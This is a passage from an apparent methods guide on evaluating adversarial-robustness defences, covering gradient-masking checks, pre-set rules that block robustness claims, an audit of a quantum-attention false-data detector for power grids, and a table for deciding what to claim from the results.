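3. Report zero gradients and gradient norms, then use BPDA or EOT if the defence needs them.
4. Run a gradient-free attack on at least 200 images.
5. Attack the same network with the defence removed. If PGD works well there, the defence is probably interfering with the attack.
6. Plot held-out accuracy during training under a longer attack with a different loss.

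If the repaired white-box attack reduces robust accuracy to 20 per cent and the other attacks lower it almost no further, the paper can report 20 per cent as a credible upper bound. Whether the defence is useful depends on how that figure compares with adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44 per cent against AutoAttack at a similar budget. A defence that is combined with adversarial training and still ends at 20 per cent has probably made the network weaker, as k-winners-take-all did.

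### Checks that block a claim

Reviewers request checks after the results are in, but evaluators can also decide in advance which failed checks will stop them from claiming robustness. Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *When Normalization Selects the Sign* to audit a small detector of false data in power-grid measurements. The detector uses quantum attention, an attention mechanism that runs on a simulated four-qubit circuit. They trained it from ten random seeds under five conditions: with all three special modules, with each module removed in turn, and with none.

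For each of the 50 combinations, they chose one example beforehand and ran four checks at a budget of 0.15:

1. PGD with a budget of 3 and 40 steps must fool the detector.
2. SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from small trial changes, must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
3. The reported loss must not fall as the budget grows.
4. PGD must reach a higher loss than a random allowed change.

If any check failed, they would make no robustness claim for that combination. All 50 passed, so the rule never blocked anything.

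The third check could not have failed, because Friedewald and colleagues carried forward the strongest attack from smaller budgets, which guarantees that the reported loss never falls as the budget grows. Carrying it forward is sound, since the smaller change is still allowed under a larger budget. They also kept the separate PGD results, in which the loss fell at some point in 5 of the 40 distinct evaluations (the other ten reused earlier ones). A rule based on those results would have blocked some claims, though the falls may only mean that ten steps from a single starting point were too few.

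The second check may also have been easy to pass. If the stated SPSA update size is the distance each value moves per step, ten steps can move a value by at most 0.089, which is too little to reach the edge of the 0.15 budget.

One example per combination is very little evidence. Each combination is a separately trained detector, and if a fault affects a fifth of a detector's inputs, one random example has only a 20 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with 99 per cent for twenty examples. Friedewald and colleagues had already run PGD and SPSA on 20 examples for each detector, so they could have extended the second check without extra computation. Their wider results do cover this comparison, and PGD supplied the strongest attack in 3,198 of 3,200 cases.

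If a single failure blocks the claim, testing more inputs makes it more likely that a sound evaluation will be blocked. Suppose a sound evaluation fails a check on 1 per cent of inputs by chance. The rule would block it 18 per cent of the time with 20 inputs and almost always with 1,000. A better rule sets a tolerated share of failures in advance, for instance that a gradient-free attack may find new adversarial examples on at most 1 per cent of inputs.

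The audit also shows how much can go wrong in an evaluation that passes every check. One module scaled down the detector's inputs. With the attacker given the same budgets either way, removing the module lowered accuracy, averaged over those budgets, from 35.8 to 30.8 per cent. But some test examples began as clean measurements and kept the label "clean" after the attack added false data, so a detector that correctly noticed the false data was counted as fooled. When Friedewald and colleagues used only examples that already contained false data, they could no longer establish a benefit from the module.

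The comparison also depended on where they measured the budget. At the same physical budget, average accuracy on all the examples with false data was 39.5 per cent with the module and 35.9 per cent without it. When they matched an upper limit on how far the attack could shift the input to the quantum circuit, the detector without the module scored 53.9 per cent. They concluded that neither comparison shows whether the module itself improves robustness. The four checks tested for masked gradients, so they could not have revealed either problem.

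Fixing checks in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing thresholds that a favoured defence happens to meet, but only if the plan covers the whole analysis. Friedewald and colleagues specified each follow-up test before running it but after seeing earlier results, and they acknowledge that this is not preregistration.

The plan should set a minimum set of attacks and let the evaluator add any number of others after seeing the results, because a new attack can only lower the pooled accuracy. In a comparison between two defences, however, extra effort against only one of them would be unfair. The paper should also report any failed check beside the accuracy, because suppressing failed evaluations would deprive readers of useful evidence.

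### Acting on the results

Once the checks are complete, the evaluator can use this table to decide what to claim:

| Outcome | Meaning | Claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag raised | The attack may have missed adversarial examples | An upper bound only, with the flag reported beside it | Repair the attack, rerun it and pool the results |
| No flag raised | The checks found no known fault in the inputs tested | A credible upper bound under the stated attacks | Try another attack designed for this defence |
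| Diagnostics in conflict | At least one check missed a fault or gave a false alarm | The lowest pooled accuracy, with the conflict described | Examine the inputs on which the checks disagree |

When diagnostics conflict, a valid adversarial example is stronger evidence than any number of converged loss curves. If the loss has settled and ten restarts give the same result, but a gradient-free attack fools the model on another 8 per cent of images, the gradient attack has failed on those images. The evaluator should start with them when repairing the gradient attack.

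A conflict can also come from a false alarm. Suppose an attack with no perturbation budget fails on four of ten images, but several different attacks at the normal budget give nearly the same robust accuracy. The evaluator should first check that the attack with no budget had enough steps to move each pixel across its full range. If a longer run succeeds on all ten images, the evaluator can withdraw the flag and report both runs. If it still fails, the flag should stay in the paper, even if nobody has found an attack that lowers the accuracy.
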